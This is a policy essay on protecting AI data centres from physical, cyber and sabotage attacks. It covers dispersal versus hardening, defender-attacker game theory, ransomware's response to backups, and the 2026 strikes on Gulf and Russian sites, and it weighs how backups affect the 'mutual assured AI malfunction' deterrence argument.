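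Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) by participants who could join and leave freely. The paper describes this as the largest run of its kind. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, based on a common rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by tokens by six. Kimi K2.5 needed about 12 times as many, and GPT-5 about 140 times as many if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

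Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which a site can do with a recent copy of the weights. The site then sends back text and scores instead of terabytes of corrections. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way on scattered machines and described the method in *INTELLECT-2*.

Training with infrequent data exchanges has worked at roughly a hundredth of GPT-5's scale, and multi-site training at the largest scale has worked with fast links. Neither result proves that a leading laboratory could divide its biggest run among sites on different continents without losing quality, but the arithmetic suggests that the network would not prevent it.

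### The UAE's redesigned campus

The United Arab Emirates planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI computing in one place. During President Trump's visit in 2025, American and Emirati partners announced the UAE–US AI Campus, a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) site in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company that the country's national security adviser controls, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

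The review began soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The campus therefore lost any protection from secrecy before its first computers were due to start.

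On 11 September Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The sources described these changes:

- The first phase would go ahead at the original site, with modifications against attacks from the air.
- The rest would probably move to several other locations.
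- Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.
- The new design would include interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that its details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This is compatible with the sources' account, since a company can build the first phase on schedule while planners redraw the rest. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah had reported a few days earlier that construction continued through the war after measures were taken to protect workers. Reuters couldn't determine how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

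Dubai is also considering underground construction for its new main airport (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*), so the government's concern evidently extends beyond AI.

The redesign would limit the damage from one successful attack more than it would reduce the chance of an attack. If the remaining 4 gigawatts were split among eight 500-megawatt sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the total capacity. But the UAE is small, so all the new sites would be within range of the same missiles. The March strikes damaged two of Amazon's three sites there in two days. The first gigawatt would also remain a $30 billion target at a location Iran claims to know.

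Even on the original campus, some buildings would have been kilometres apart, so a single blast could not have destroyed them all. The campus would also have been easier to surround with air defence than nine scattered sites. Its main weakness may have been its shared supplies, and dispersing the buildings reduces that weakness only if planners disperse the supplies too.

### What distant sites can still share

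Placing sites far apart does not protect them against the failure of a supply they share. If five distant sites all get their gas from one pipeline that has a 1 per cent chance a year of a long failure, the chance of losing all five at once is at least 1 per cent a year.

Yandex had such a problem before any drone attack. When a substation failed for about three hours, one of its data centres had to run on diesel generators, according to Data Center Dynamics' *yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*. Network control and security stayed on, but customers with applications only in that zone, ru-central1-b, were offline throughout the recovery. Power problems were also reported in the zone on the night of the Sasovo strike.

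Neighbours share the risk as well. After the strike near Vladimir, two substations shut down and about 5,000 residents lost power, according to UA.News.

| Shared supply | What a failure does to the sites | How an owner can reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Substation, which converts high-voltage power for local use | Cuts grid power to every site it feeds | A second line from another substation, and generators that can carry the important work |
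| Gas pipeline | Stops the turbines at several sites once local fuel runs out | Turbines that also burn stored fuel, or a grid connection |
| Cable landing, where an undersea cable comes ashore | Separates healthy sites from foreign users and backups | Cables that land on different coasts, and overland routes |
| Control system | Stops or misconfigures many sites at once | Separate accounts, updates at one site at a time, and local manual control |

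Control systems are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a map. In Meta's 2021 outage, one configuration error cut off all its data centres. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned in October 2026 that the undersea cables connected to Gulf data centres would be targets if fighting resumed, as would the data centres themselves.

An owner can find supplies that its sites share by tracing each site's power, fuel, water, fibre and software back to its source and comparing the results. Suppliers don't always reveal their routes, and two companies may sell fibre in the same trench, so it is more reliable to disconnect one supply on purpose and see which sites are affected.

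### When one strong site beats many weak ones

Splitting a site into smaller ones doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. One site with a 2 per cent yearly chance of destruction loses 2 per cent of its capacity a year on average, and so do ten small sites with the same chance each. Dispersal makes the owner much less likely to lose everything at once, but more likely to lose at least one site.

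Suppose an enemy can destroy three unprotected sites before the defenders recover. An owner with ten equal, unprotected sites keeps 70 per cent of its capacity. Another owner has spent the same money on one hardened site, which has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the same attack intact. That owner keeps more capacity on average, 80 per cent, but has a 20 per cent chance of losing all of it.

The better choice depends on what the capacity is for. Dispersal suits a service that answers users' requests, because the service can still do a great deal with 70 per cent of its capacity but would stop entirely with none. A training run with a deadline may need at least three quarters of its chips to finish on time. If so, the ten sites would certainly miss the deadline, while the hardened site would have an 80 per cent chance of meeting it.

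Some protection costs nearly the same for a small site as for a large one. If air defence costs $500 million per site, protecting ten sites of 500 megawatts costs $5 billion, about 3 per cent of the $150 billion that 5 gigawatts would cost at Stargate UAE's price. For a 10-megawatt site worth $300 million, the same defence would cost more than the site itself. Small sites therefore have to rely on secrecy, cheap screens and there being many of them.

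One strong site is also better than several small ones when theft would be worse than loss, when a mine or bunker is already available, or when the small sites would all depend on the same substation. Small sites are better if the enemy has weapons that can defeat any affordable amount of concrete.

Owners can combine these methods. Rostelecom describes three levels of protection: a backup site with copies of the data, computing spread over distant sites, and underground halls for the most serious threats. The Russian ministry's guidelines rank data centres by the harm their loss would cause. The top tier is for data centres whose failure could disrupt important state functions for an hour or more, and CNews reports that the ministry prefers underground, rock or bunker sites for them. Ordinary corporate data centres are in the lowest tier.

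An AI company could apply the same test within its own network. The key shares, the newest checkpoints and the control servers need little power, and each could fit in a small hardened room. Most of the accelerators could then stay in ordinary buildings, far apart and on separate power supplies.

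## How a defender's choices change what attackers do

An owner who moves the key shares into a bunker but leaves the accelerators in ordinary buildings also changes which of the two an attacker would rather strike. Attackers, unlike worn-out drives, respond to precautions, and economists study this response as a game between a defender and an attacker.

### The defender moves first

In the basic model, the defender moves first by spending money on walls, guards or backups. The attacker sees the result and picks the option with the highest net gain:

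net gain = p × a − c

An attacker's expected net gain is the chance of success times the value of success to the attacker, minus the full cost of trying. Besides weapons and people, that cost can include the retaliation the attacker expects and whatever else it could have done with the same resources (Bier, 2005, *Choosing What to Protect*). If no attack has a positive expected net gain, the attacker stays away.

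*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) describes a simple case with two sites and a fixed budget. Suppose the owner has $300 million to spend on defence, and destroying site A would be worth $8 billion to the attacker and destroying site B $4 billion. An attack on an undefended site always succeeds, and every $100 million the owner spends on a site halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. Both sites cost the same to attack, so cost doesn't affect which one the attacker chooses.

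| Spent on A | Spent on B | Expected gain at A | Expected gain at B | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion | A |
| $300 million | Nothing | $1 billion | $4 billion | B |
| $200 million | $100 million | $2 billion | $2 billion | Either |

The last row is the best the owner can do. If the owner moved money from one site to the other, the attacker's gain from striking the first would rise above $2 billion, and it would strike there. The best defence therefore makes the sites equally attractive to the attacker, as long as the owner can afford to defend them all. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves a general version of this result. The defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the sites differently. When several options are equally good for the attacker,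 it strikes the one that hurts the defender least, because the defender can make the others slightly worse for the attacker.

With only $100 million, the owner should spend it all on A. That lowers the attacker's expected gain there to $4 billion, the same as at B, which is left undefended. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) also finds that leaving a site undefended can be best, in a model where the defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. That uncertainty is a reason to spread spending across sites, because an attacker may care more about publicity than damage, and a famous AI campus could be worth more to it than a larger, little-known one.

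In their model, making one site too secure can also increase the owner's expected loss. Suppose an attacker values two sites equally, but a successful attack would cost the owner $1 billion at the first and $10 billion at the second. If attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time at the first site and 30 per cent at the second, the attacker chooses the second, and the owner's expected loss is $3 billion. If the owner reduced security at the first site until attacks there succeeded 31 per cent of the time, the attacker would switch, and the expected loss would fall to $310 million. An owner should be very reluctant to weaken security where people work, but can at least stop adding protection to a site that attackers already avoid.

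Protecting sites individually becomes a poor investment when there are many similar targets. If an enemy makes one attack a year on a group of identical $1 billion sites, and $10 million a year per site would halve its chance of success, protecting all of them saves $500 million a year, which makes it worthwhile for up to 50 sites. Protecting only some of them sends the attacker to the rest. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) therefore also considers spending on intelligence and border defence, which can protect every site at once. National air defence works similarly where it covers a whole region. The largest AI campuses are few enough to be worth protecting individually, unlike a country's ordinary server rooms.

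### When owners push attacks onto each other

The calculation changes if the sites belong to different companies. Suppose two owners have identical sites worth $1 billion each, and an attacker is equally likely to strike either, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Each owner's expected loss is $250 million. If the first spends $100 million to cut the chance of success at its own site to 40 per cent, the attacker goes to the second, whose expected loss doubles to $500 million. The second owner then spends $100 million too, and the attacker is again equally likely to strike either. Each owner now has an expected loss of $200 million and has spent $100 million, which leaves it $50 million worse off than if neither had spent anything.

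Bier calls this a security race. A single decision-maker responsible for both sites would not have bought the extra protection, because it cost $200 million and saved only $100 million in total. A race can happen simply because companies care more about their own losses than their neighbours', even if they wish their neighbours no harm. A government that subsidises protection at one company's campus should therefore consider where the attacker would go instead.

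Some precautions also protect others. A company that removes a virus from its own computers makes the virus less likely to spread elsewhere. Owners tend to spend too little on such precautions because part of the benefit goes to someone else.

### When to publish defences and when to hide them

Bier and colleagues find that a defender is generally better off if the attacker can see its defences. A defender that reveals its defences can still choose the ones it would have chosen in secret, so it can't do worse. It may do better, because visible protection at the most valuable site can lead the attacker to choose another target or give up.

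The result assumes that owners can divide their spending finely, that the first dollar at a site helps most, and that attackers already know what each site is worth. Bier describes several cases where these assumptions fail:

- **Some defences can't be divided.** If an owner has one mobile air-defence unit and two equal sites, an attacker who knows where the unit is will strike the other site. An attacker who has to guess will meet it half the time.
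- **Guards can reveal what is valuable.** A thief who doesn't know which server holds the weights can look for the one with the most protection. Owners can use this against thieves with a "honeypot", a decoy system that appears to contain something worth stealing.
- **A strong defence can attract some attackers.** Certain hackers take pride in breaking into well-protected systems, so publicity about a vault may increase its value to them.

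Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack, but it may also show the enemy that the site is weak. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, finds that concealing the weakness generally matters more than reducing it when an extra dollar buys no more safety at a weak site than at a strong one. An owner should then spend the same way whether or not a site is weak. If an extra dollar buys more safety at the weak site, protecting it may be worth the risk of revealing the weakness.

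An AI company can apply these results by disclosing that it has distant backups and publishing the audited results of its restore drills, while keeping secret where the offline copies are and who holds the key shares. An attacker who knows that the model will survive has less reason to try to destroy it, and can know this without knowing where the copies are.

### Destroy, steal or tamper

The options in the model can also be different attacks on the same site. Suppose a rival wants to get ahead of a laboratory that has no backups of an unfinished AI model. The values below are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

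| Attack | Value to the attacker | Chance of success | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 300 | 50% | 40 | 110 |
| Steal | 400 | 20% | 20 | 60 |
| Tamper | 240 | 25% | 20 | 40 |

Destruction is the attacker's best choice, even though stealing the model would be worth more if it worked. The laboratory then starts copying its checkpoints to a distant site and keeping old versions. Destruction would still put the machines out of action, but the work would survive, so the value of destruction to the attacker falls from 300 to 60. The value of tampering falls to 160, because the laboratory can return to a clean version once it notices. The chance of theft succeeding rises slightly, to 22 per cent, because there is now a second site to steal from.

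The next table shows how the backups and two further measures change the net gains. Strict limits on outgoing data cut the chance of theft to 4 per cent. Checking every checkpoint and the training data then cuts the chance of successful tampering to 10 per cent.

| Attack | No backups | Backups | Plus limits on outgoing data | Plus checks for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 110 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
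| Steal | 60 | 68 | −4 | −4 |
| Tamper | 40 | 20 | 20 | −4 |
| Best choice | Destroy | Steal | Tamper | No attack |

This shift from one target or method to another is called displacement. Backups still help, because the attacker's best option is now worth 68 instead of 110. The laboratory's losses may fall further. If destruction would have cost it $350 million and a theft would cost it $250 million, its expected loss has fallen from $175 million to $55 million.

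For a dangerous model whose theft would cause $5 billion of harm, however, the same backups raise the expected harm from $175 million to $1.1 billion, so the owner should tighten protection against theft first.

The example also assumes that one attacker can do all three things. A drone unit can't start stealing weights when a laboratory makes backups, although the state that commands it may also have hackers. A state at war may mainly want to stop the service. If 250 of the original 300 came from the interruption and only 50 from the lost work, the net gain from destruction after the backups would be 85, still the highest of the three. Only spare machines elsewhere would reduce that gain much further.

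### What ransomware gangs did about backups

The closest real test of this prediction is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Early gangs usually did only this, so a victim with a good backup could restore the files and refuse to pay.

In late 2019 a gang called Maze began copying files before encrypting them, and published material from victims who didn't pay. Many other gangs adopted the method, known as double extortion. A backup can help a victim recover encrypted files without paying, but it doesn't stop a gang from publishing the copies. Some criminals later stopped encrypting files at all. In 2023 the Clop gang stole data from a large number of organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and demanded money only for not publishing it.

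The order of events fits the model, but gangs may have added theft for reasons other than better backups. Two threats put more pressure on a victim than one, even if the victim has no backup. The European Union's data protection law had applied since 2018 and made leaks more expensive for companies. Gangs had also begun to spend longer inside a network before encrypting it, which gave them time to copy files with little extra effort. Once Maze had shown that the method worked, other gangs could imitate it.

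How ransomware gangs treat backups is better evidence. Many look for a victim's backups and delete them before encrypting anything, which they probably wouldn't do if backups didn't reduce their income. This suggests that backups influenced the gangs' methods, but it doesn't show how much backups contributed to the move to data theft.

Counting attacks can't show whether better backups have led ransomware gangs to steal data. Victims who pay quietly may never tell the police, and the websites where gangs publish stolen files mostly list victims who refused to pay. A useful study would compare similar companies with and without working backups, and record what the gangs took and demanded. Even that could miss part of the effect, because a gang often doesn't know how good a victim's backups are until it is inside the network. It chooses its methods for the average victim, so good backups at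 some companies may have made theft more likely at companies without any.

Ransomware also shows a weakness of the three-option example, because an intruder who has entered a network can both steal and encrypt data, and most gangs began doing both. An AI laboratory should likewise expect that a hacker who reaches its weights may copy them first and then try to erase every version.

### Displacement between physical targets

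Bier cites a review by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler of the "substitution effect", in which terrorists move from protected targets to others. In the best-known example, hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in the 1970s, but other kinds of hostage-taking became more common. Patrick Brandt and Sandler reported in 2010 that attacks had also moved away from government and military targets as these became harder to hit.

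These findings make displacement plausible for data centres, but they don't show how large it would be. Many terrorist groups want attention and can get it by attacking many different targets. A state that wants to slow a rival's AI development has fewer alternative targets, because large clusters are rare. It might instead attack the power supply, the chip factories or the staff. Attacks on staff would be the worst of these for the owner as well as the victims, because the loss of a person can't be undone. Protection for engineers, at work and while travelling, should therefore improve along with protection for the machines.

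Displacement can also be a sign of success. Bier notes that occasional small attacks may mean a defence has steered attackers away from something more damaging. An owner who looks only at the number of attacks might wrongly conclude that the defence had failed.

### Whether replaceable machines invite attack

The model so far treats the cost of attacking as fixed. However, the features that let an owner recover from a strike might also make the strike cheaper in political terms. The argument has four steps:

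- The attacker wants to hurt an enemy or send it a warning, but fears a wider war.
- A data centre employs few people for its size, so a strike at night may kill nobody.
- The owner can buy new machines and restore the files, so the damage looks reversible.
- The enemy's government and public will therefore accept a limited response, and the attacker expects less retaliation than after a strike on a barracks or a refinery.

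In the formula, better recovery reduces a, the value of the attack, but may also reduce c, the cost. Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, would be worth 100 to the attacker if it succeeded, and would cost the attacker 100, mostly through retaliation. The net gain is 0.8 × 100 − 100 = −20, so the attacker holds back. Better recovery then lowers the value to 60. If the expected cost falls only to 70, the net gain is −22 and the attacker still holds back. If the cost falls to 40, the net gain is +8, so better recovery has made the attack worthwhile.

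The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that few people suffer. The March strikes on Amazon interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the Gulf, according to Kahn. If a hospital's records or an ambulance dispatch system ran in the same building, patients could die even if the server halls were empty. An attacker usually can't know which customers depend on a cloud site, and sometimes the customers don't know either. The halls also aren't always empty, because technicians and guards work at night, and firefighters arrive while the building may still be in danger. The staff of MiroHost in Kyiv survived because they were in a shelter.

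The attacker also cannot control how the other side interprets the strike. Commercial clouds run military work too. Kahn reports that American forces use Amazon's cloud, including for intelligence functions that run on Anthropic's model Claude. A government could treat the loss of such a site as an attack on its armed forces, whatever the attacker intended. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London whom Kahn quotes, warns that local wars could spread as armies strike distant command centres and the data centres that support them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI data centres to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and few governments would regard a strike on those as mild.

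The argument is also weaker when the owner can really undo the damage quickly, because the attacker has then achieved little. It therefore applies best to attackers who want to send a warning, and to cases where the damage looks easier to repair than it is. A site that recovers quickly is a poor target for an attacker who wants to deprive the enemy of computing for as long as possible.

### Whether visible resilience deters

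The opposite claim is that an owner can prevent attacks by showing that they would achieve nothing. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by threat of punishment. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) lists ways to deter an attacker, including making targets less attractive, raising the cost of an attack and reducing the attacker's means. If users barely notice when one of ten sites goes offline, an enemy who wants to interrupt the service gains almost nothing by striking one.

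Resilience deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, believes in it and cares about disrupting the service. An attacker that wants dramatic pictures of a fire can get them from a site whose users have all moved elsewhere. The resilience must also be strong enough, because Zhuang and Bier show that a better defence can make an attacker try less hard or harder.

Suppose success is worth 100 to an attacker, each attempt costs 5, and one successful attempt is enough. The attacker decides in advance how many attempts to make and adds another as long as it raises the expected gain by more than 5.

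| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts worth making | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 94% |
| 20% | 7 | 79% |
| 4% | None | 0% |

A moderate improvement in defence leads an attacker to make nearly twice as many attempts and helps the defender only a little, while a large improvement ends the attack. Redundancy could have a similar effect. An enemy that sees a company running on two sites may strike both, but it might leave alone a company running on twenty. Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex sites within four nights fit this pattern, but they would also fit a plan to hit every site within reach from the start.

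### How to tell the two claims apart

The two claims make different predictions about which sites attackers choose.

| Observation | If replaceability invites attack | If resilience deters attack |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reach two similar sites and knows that one recovers faster | It strikes the one that recovers faster | It strikes the slower one |
| An owner publishes successful recovery drills | Attacks become more likely | Attacks become less likely |
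| A strike destroys a site whose data and services have copies elsewhere | Retaliation is mild, and more strikes follow | The attacker gains little and turns to other targets |

The 2026 strikes don't show how an owner's ability to replace machines affects attackers' choices. Amazon can replace its machines and Yandex can't lawfully replace its own, yet both were targeted. Nobody outside the attackers' governments knows which sites they considered and rejected. AI is also becoming more important to armies and economies, which could increase attacks however well owners prepare to recover. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, expects more physical attacks on data centres for that reason.

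Researchers could learn more from internal planning documents, if a government ever releases them, or from a longer record of strikes that includes how quickly each site could recover and what the attacker knew about it. Even a long record would be biased, because it would leave out sites that deterred attackers.

### What the attackers said in 2026

Attackers' public statements in 2026 emphasise retaliation and the military use of their targets. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the data centre's role "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Russia gave a similar reason for striking Dnipro, and Ukraine called its attacks on Yandex retaliation. None of these statements mentions low casualties, replaceable machines or the quality of backups.

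This is weak evidence against both claims, because governments publish such statements to justify what they did. A state that chose a data centre because it expected little outrage would have no reason to admit it. But the effort to find a military purpose suggests that the attackers expected criticism, so they probably didn't see data centres as targets nobody would care about.

Some statements may not describe a decision. Clancy and Naugle say that debris from a downed drone damaged the Bahrain site, and Amazon mentioned only a strike nearby. If Clancy and Naugle are right, Fars may have claimed an accident as a success. Kahn adds that outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected American military computing, so they can't compare Iran's stated aim with the result.

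Iran later chose which companies to threaten by their importance. About a month after the first strikes it listed Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and defence contractors such as Boeing as possible targets, and then threatened Stargate UAE. Clancy and Naugle, writing in June, say that Iran did not carry out these threats, although the Revolutionary Guards did claim an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain on 1 April. Iran could have held back because of air defences, a fear of retaliation or a lack of weapons. Resilience is unlikely to explain why it spared Stargate, whose first computers weren't yet running.

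The Guards' unconfirmed claim to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in July is more relevant to the two arguments. Most customers had left the region by then, so a strike could interrupt very little. If the attack happened as described, the customers' successful move elsewhere did not deter it. An attacker who valued reversible damage would also be unlikely to boast of complete destruction.

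## Whether resilient data centres weaken deterrence between states

Some strategists think that data centres built to survive an attack could threaten peace, even though they benefit their owners. They argue that a government has a reason not to seek dominance through AI as long as its rivals can sabotage the attempt. Backups, reinforced buildings and distant sites would weaken that reason by making sabotage harder.

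### The case for mutual vulnerability

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

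Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of it could quickly develop weapons no rival could resist, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. If that state lost control of the AI, its allies would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back.

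In their view, the clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and design their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly.

MAD relies on striking back, whereas MAIM relies on striking before the rival's project succeeds. The threat can restrain a government only if four premises hold:

- Rivals can see the project. The largest training runs need huge data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories so lax that a capable state can get at their information.
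- Rivals can reach it. They can choose from covert interference with training, cyberattacks and physical strikes.
- An attack would set the project back far enough to matter, for instance until the rival has caught up or the two sides have reached an agreement.
- The threat is credible. The government behind the project has to believe that its rivals would really attack, despite the risk of retaliation.

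### Why the proponents expect sites to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja think nobody can make a leading AI project safe from sabotage soon. The data centres are hard to build underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Even a protected site needs new chips, and powerful states could block their supply for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind its competitors.

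They also advise states not to harden their sites in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In their view, a government that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and justify a stronger response.

Delay is a better reason than price not to bury a large site. At the bunker prices mentioned earlier, burying one would add about a tenth to its cost, which a government could afford. But in a close race, the project could lose its lead if construction took even one extra year. Neither reason applies to a backup, which is quick and cheap to make.

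### What a backup does to the setback

Backups and dispersal are mainly relevant to the third premise. Suppose a training run needs 180 days on all of a laboratory's machines, and on day 90 an attack disables 60 per cent of them for a year.

With an up-to-date checkpoint at another site, the laboratory has 90 days of training left. At 40 per cent of the original speed, that takes 90 ÷ 0.4 = 225 days. The run ends on day 315, which is 135 days late.

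Without a checkpoint, the laboratory has to restart the 180-day training run. During the year of repairs, the remaining machines complete 0.4 × 365 = 146 days' worth of training. The other 34 days' worth runs at full speed after the repairs. The run ends on day 90 + 365 + 34 = 489, which is 309 days late.

Whether a setback of 135 days is enough for a rival to overtake depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States in 2025. With one remote copy, a leader with that advantage would still be about seven weeks ahead after the 135-day setback. Without the copy, the setback would be 309 days, and the leader would end up about four months behind.

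A rival that wanted to cause a six-month setback on day 90 would have to disable about a third of the machines if there were no checkpoint, and about two thirds if there were one. If the laboratory had spread its machines equally over ten sites, the rival would have to hit four sites without a checkpoint and seven with one. Dispersal therefore reduces what a rival can gain from a limited attack, and makes it harder to contain an attack large enough to be useful.

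The backup also changes the best time to attack.

| Day of the attack | Setback with an off-site checkpoint | Setback without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 219 days | 249 days |
| 90 | 135 days | 309 days |
| 170 | 15 days | 389 days |

A rival can wait and learn more about the project if there is no backup, because each further day of training adds a day to the setback an attack would cause. But a late attack achieves almost nothing if there is a backup, so a rival that expects one has a reason to act early, when it knows least about what the project will produce. This drawback of backups supports the proponents' worry that resilience could make a crisis worse.

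The example assumes that training slows in proportion to the lost machines, that the laboratory can't rent others, and that the rival attacks only once. The checkpoint would matter less in a larger attack. If the attack disabled every machine for a year, the setback would be 365 days with the checkpoint and 455 without it.

Unlike a single training run, an intelligence recursion would also need computing power all the time. Losing 60 per cent of the machines for a year would set it back by 219 days of full-capacity work, even with complete backups. But much of that work would be running finished models, which is easier to spread over many sites than training.

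A rival might also try to catch up by stealing the model. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that theft is arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states. A remote copy makes the model easier to steal, so it could help the rival catch up even though it also makes the model harder to destroy.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

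According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), rivals' AI projects are harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add that training across many sites or underground could hide a project from rivals. Even a rival that could see all the buildings might be unable to judge how dangerous the AI inside was.

Inspections would help, and the proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to allow them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't observe, and it needs the inspections to observe it.

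Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway, and that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. Governments would indeed misjudge each other without MAIM, but a mistaken estimate is more likely to lead to an attack if a government has promised to sabotage dangerous projects.

A rival also has to decide how much progress is too much. AI improves in small steps, with no threshold as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear weapon. A state could advance gradually without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act, which strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis adds that developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. He thinks that rivals who waited for fully automated research would have very little time to respond.

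Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

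The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. If the grid failed, everyone would notice, and only the response would be uncertain. With AI research, governments might also disagree about whether anyone had crossed the red line.

Abecassis would move the threshold to something easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. That would solve part of the problem, but it would stop advanced AI development much earlier and sacrifice some of its benefits. A limit on large data centres would also need rules for many small ones that work together.

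### Whether sabotage can do enough

Abecassis also doubts the third premise. He expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a version saved before the interference.

He makes a similar point about malicious software that destroys equipment. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the example above, losing 11 per cent of the machines for a year would delay a run with a checkpoint by only 11 days. AI hardware may also vary in type and ownership, which would make it harder to disable all at once.

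Abecassis also draws on exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other, but in the games he saw, this only slowed them down. He admits the sample is small, and players' decisions in a game are weak evidence of how much damage a real attack would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat could steer developers away from the riskiest methods, and protecting a project against it would take money and time away from research. A delay of a few months might also give governments time to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence, but these effects are much weaker than an assured malfunction.

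RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even an effective threat would persuade a government to stop its AI programme. In a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that the state would lose the programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked. If sabotage had a 70 per cent chance of ending the programme, continuing would still leave a 30 per cent chance of success, while stopping would leave none.

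However, a state that stops keeps its machines, which it can use for other work, and avoids an attack that could lead to war. The threat could therefore still persuade a cautious government, especially one that expected its rival to stop too.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A single training run uses one site or a few, so hundreds may be too high a figure for stopping one, but it becomes more realistic as companies spread their computing across more sites. Mazarr also expects that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. Its rival would therefore have to strike early, on uncertain evidence. He and his RAND colleagues warned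 that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Today governments treat training an AI model as normal and firing a missile at a data centre as outrageous, so an attacker would struggle to justify the strike.

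Hendrycks and Khoja think this attitude will change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they see as the real aggression. Governments might come to agree, but a threat has to be credible before the dangerous project succeeds, and attitudes may not change by then.

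Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviewed these arguments in December 2025 and assigned probabilities to three claims about an American lead. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If they did, he thought it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

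These are one person's judgements, and Delaney notes that the claims affect each other. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Still, his six-month test shows how much backups could matter. In the training example, the attack passes the test at 309 days without a checkpoint but fails it at 135 days with one.

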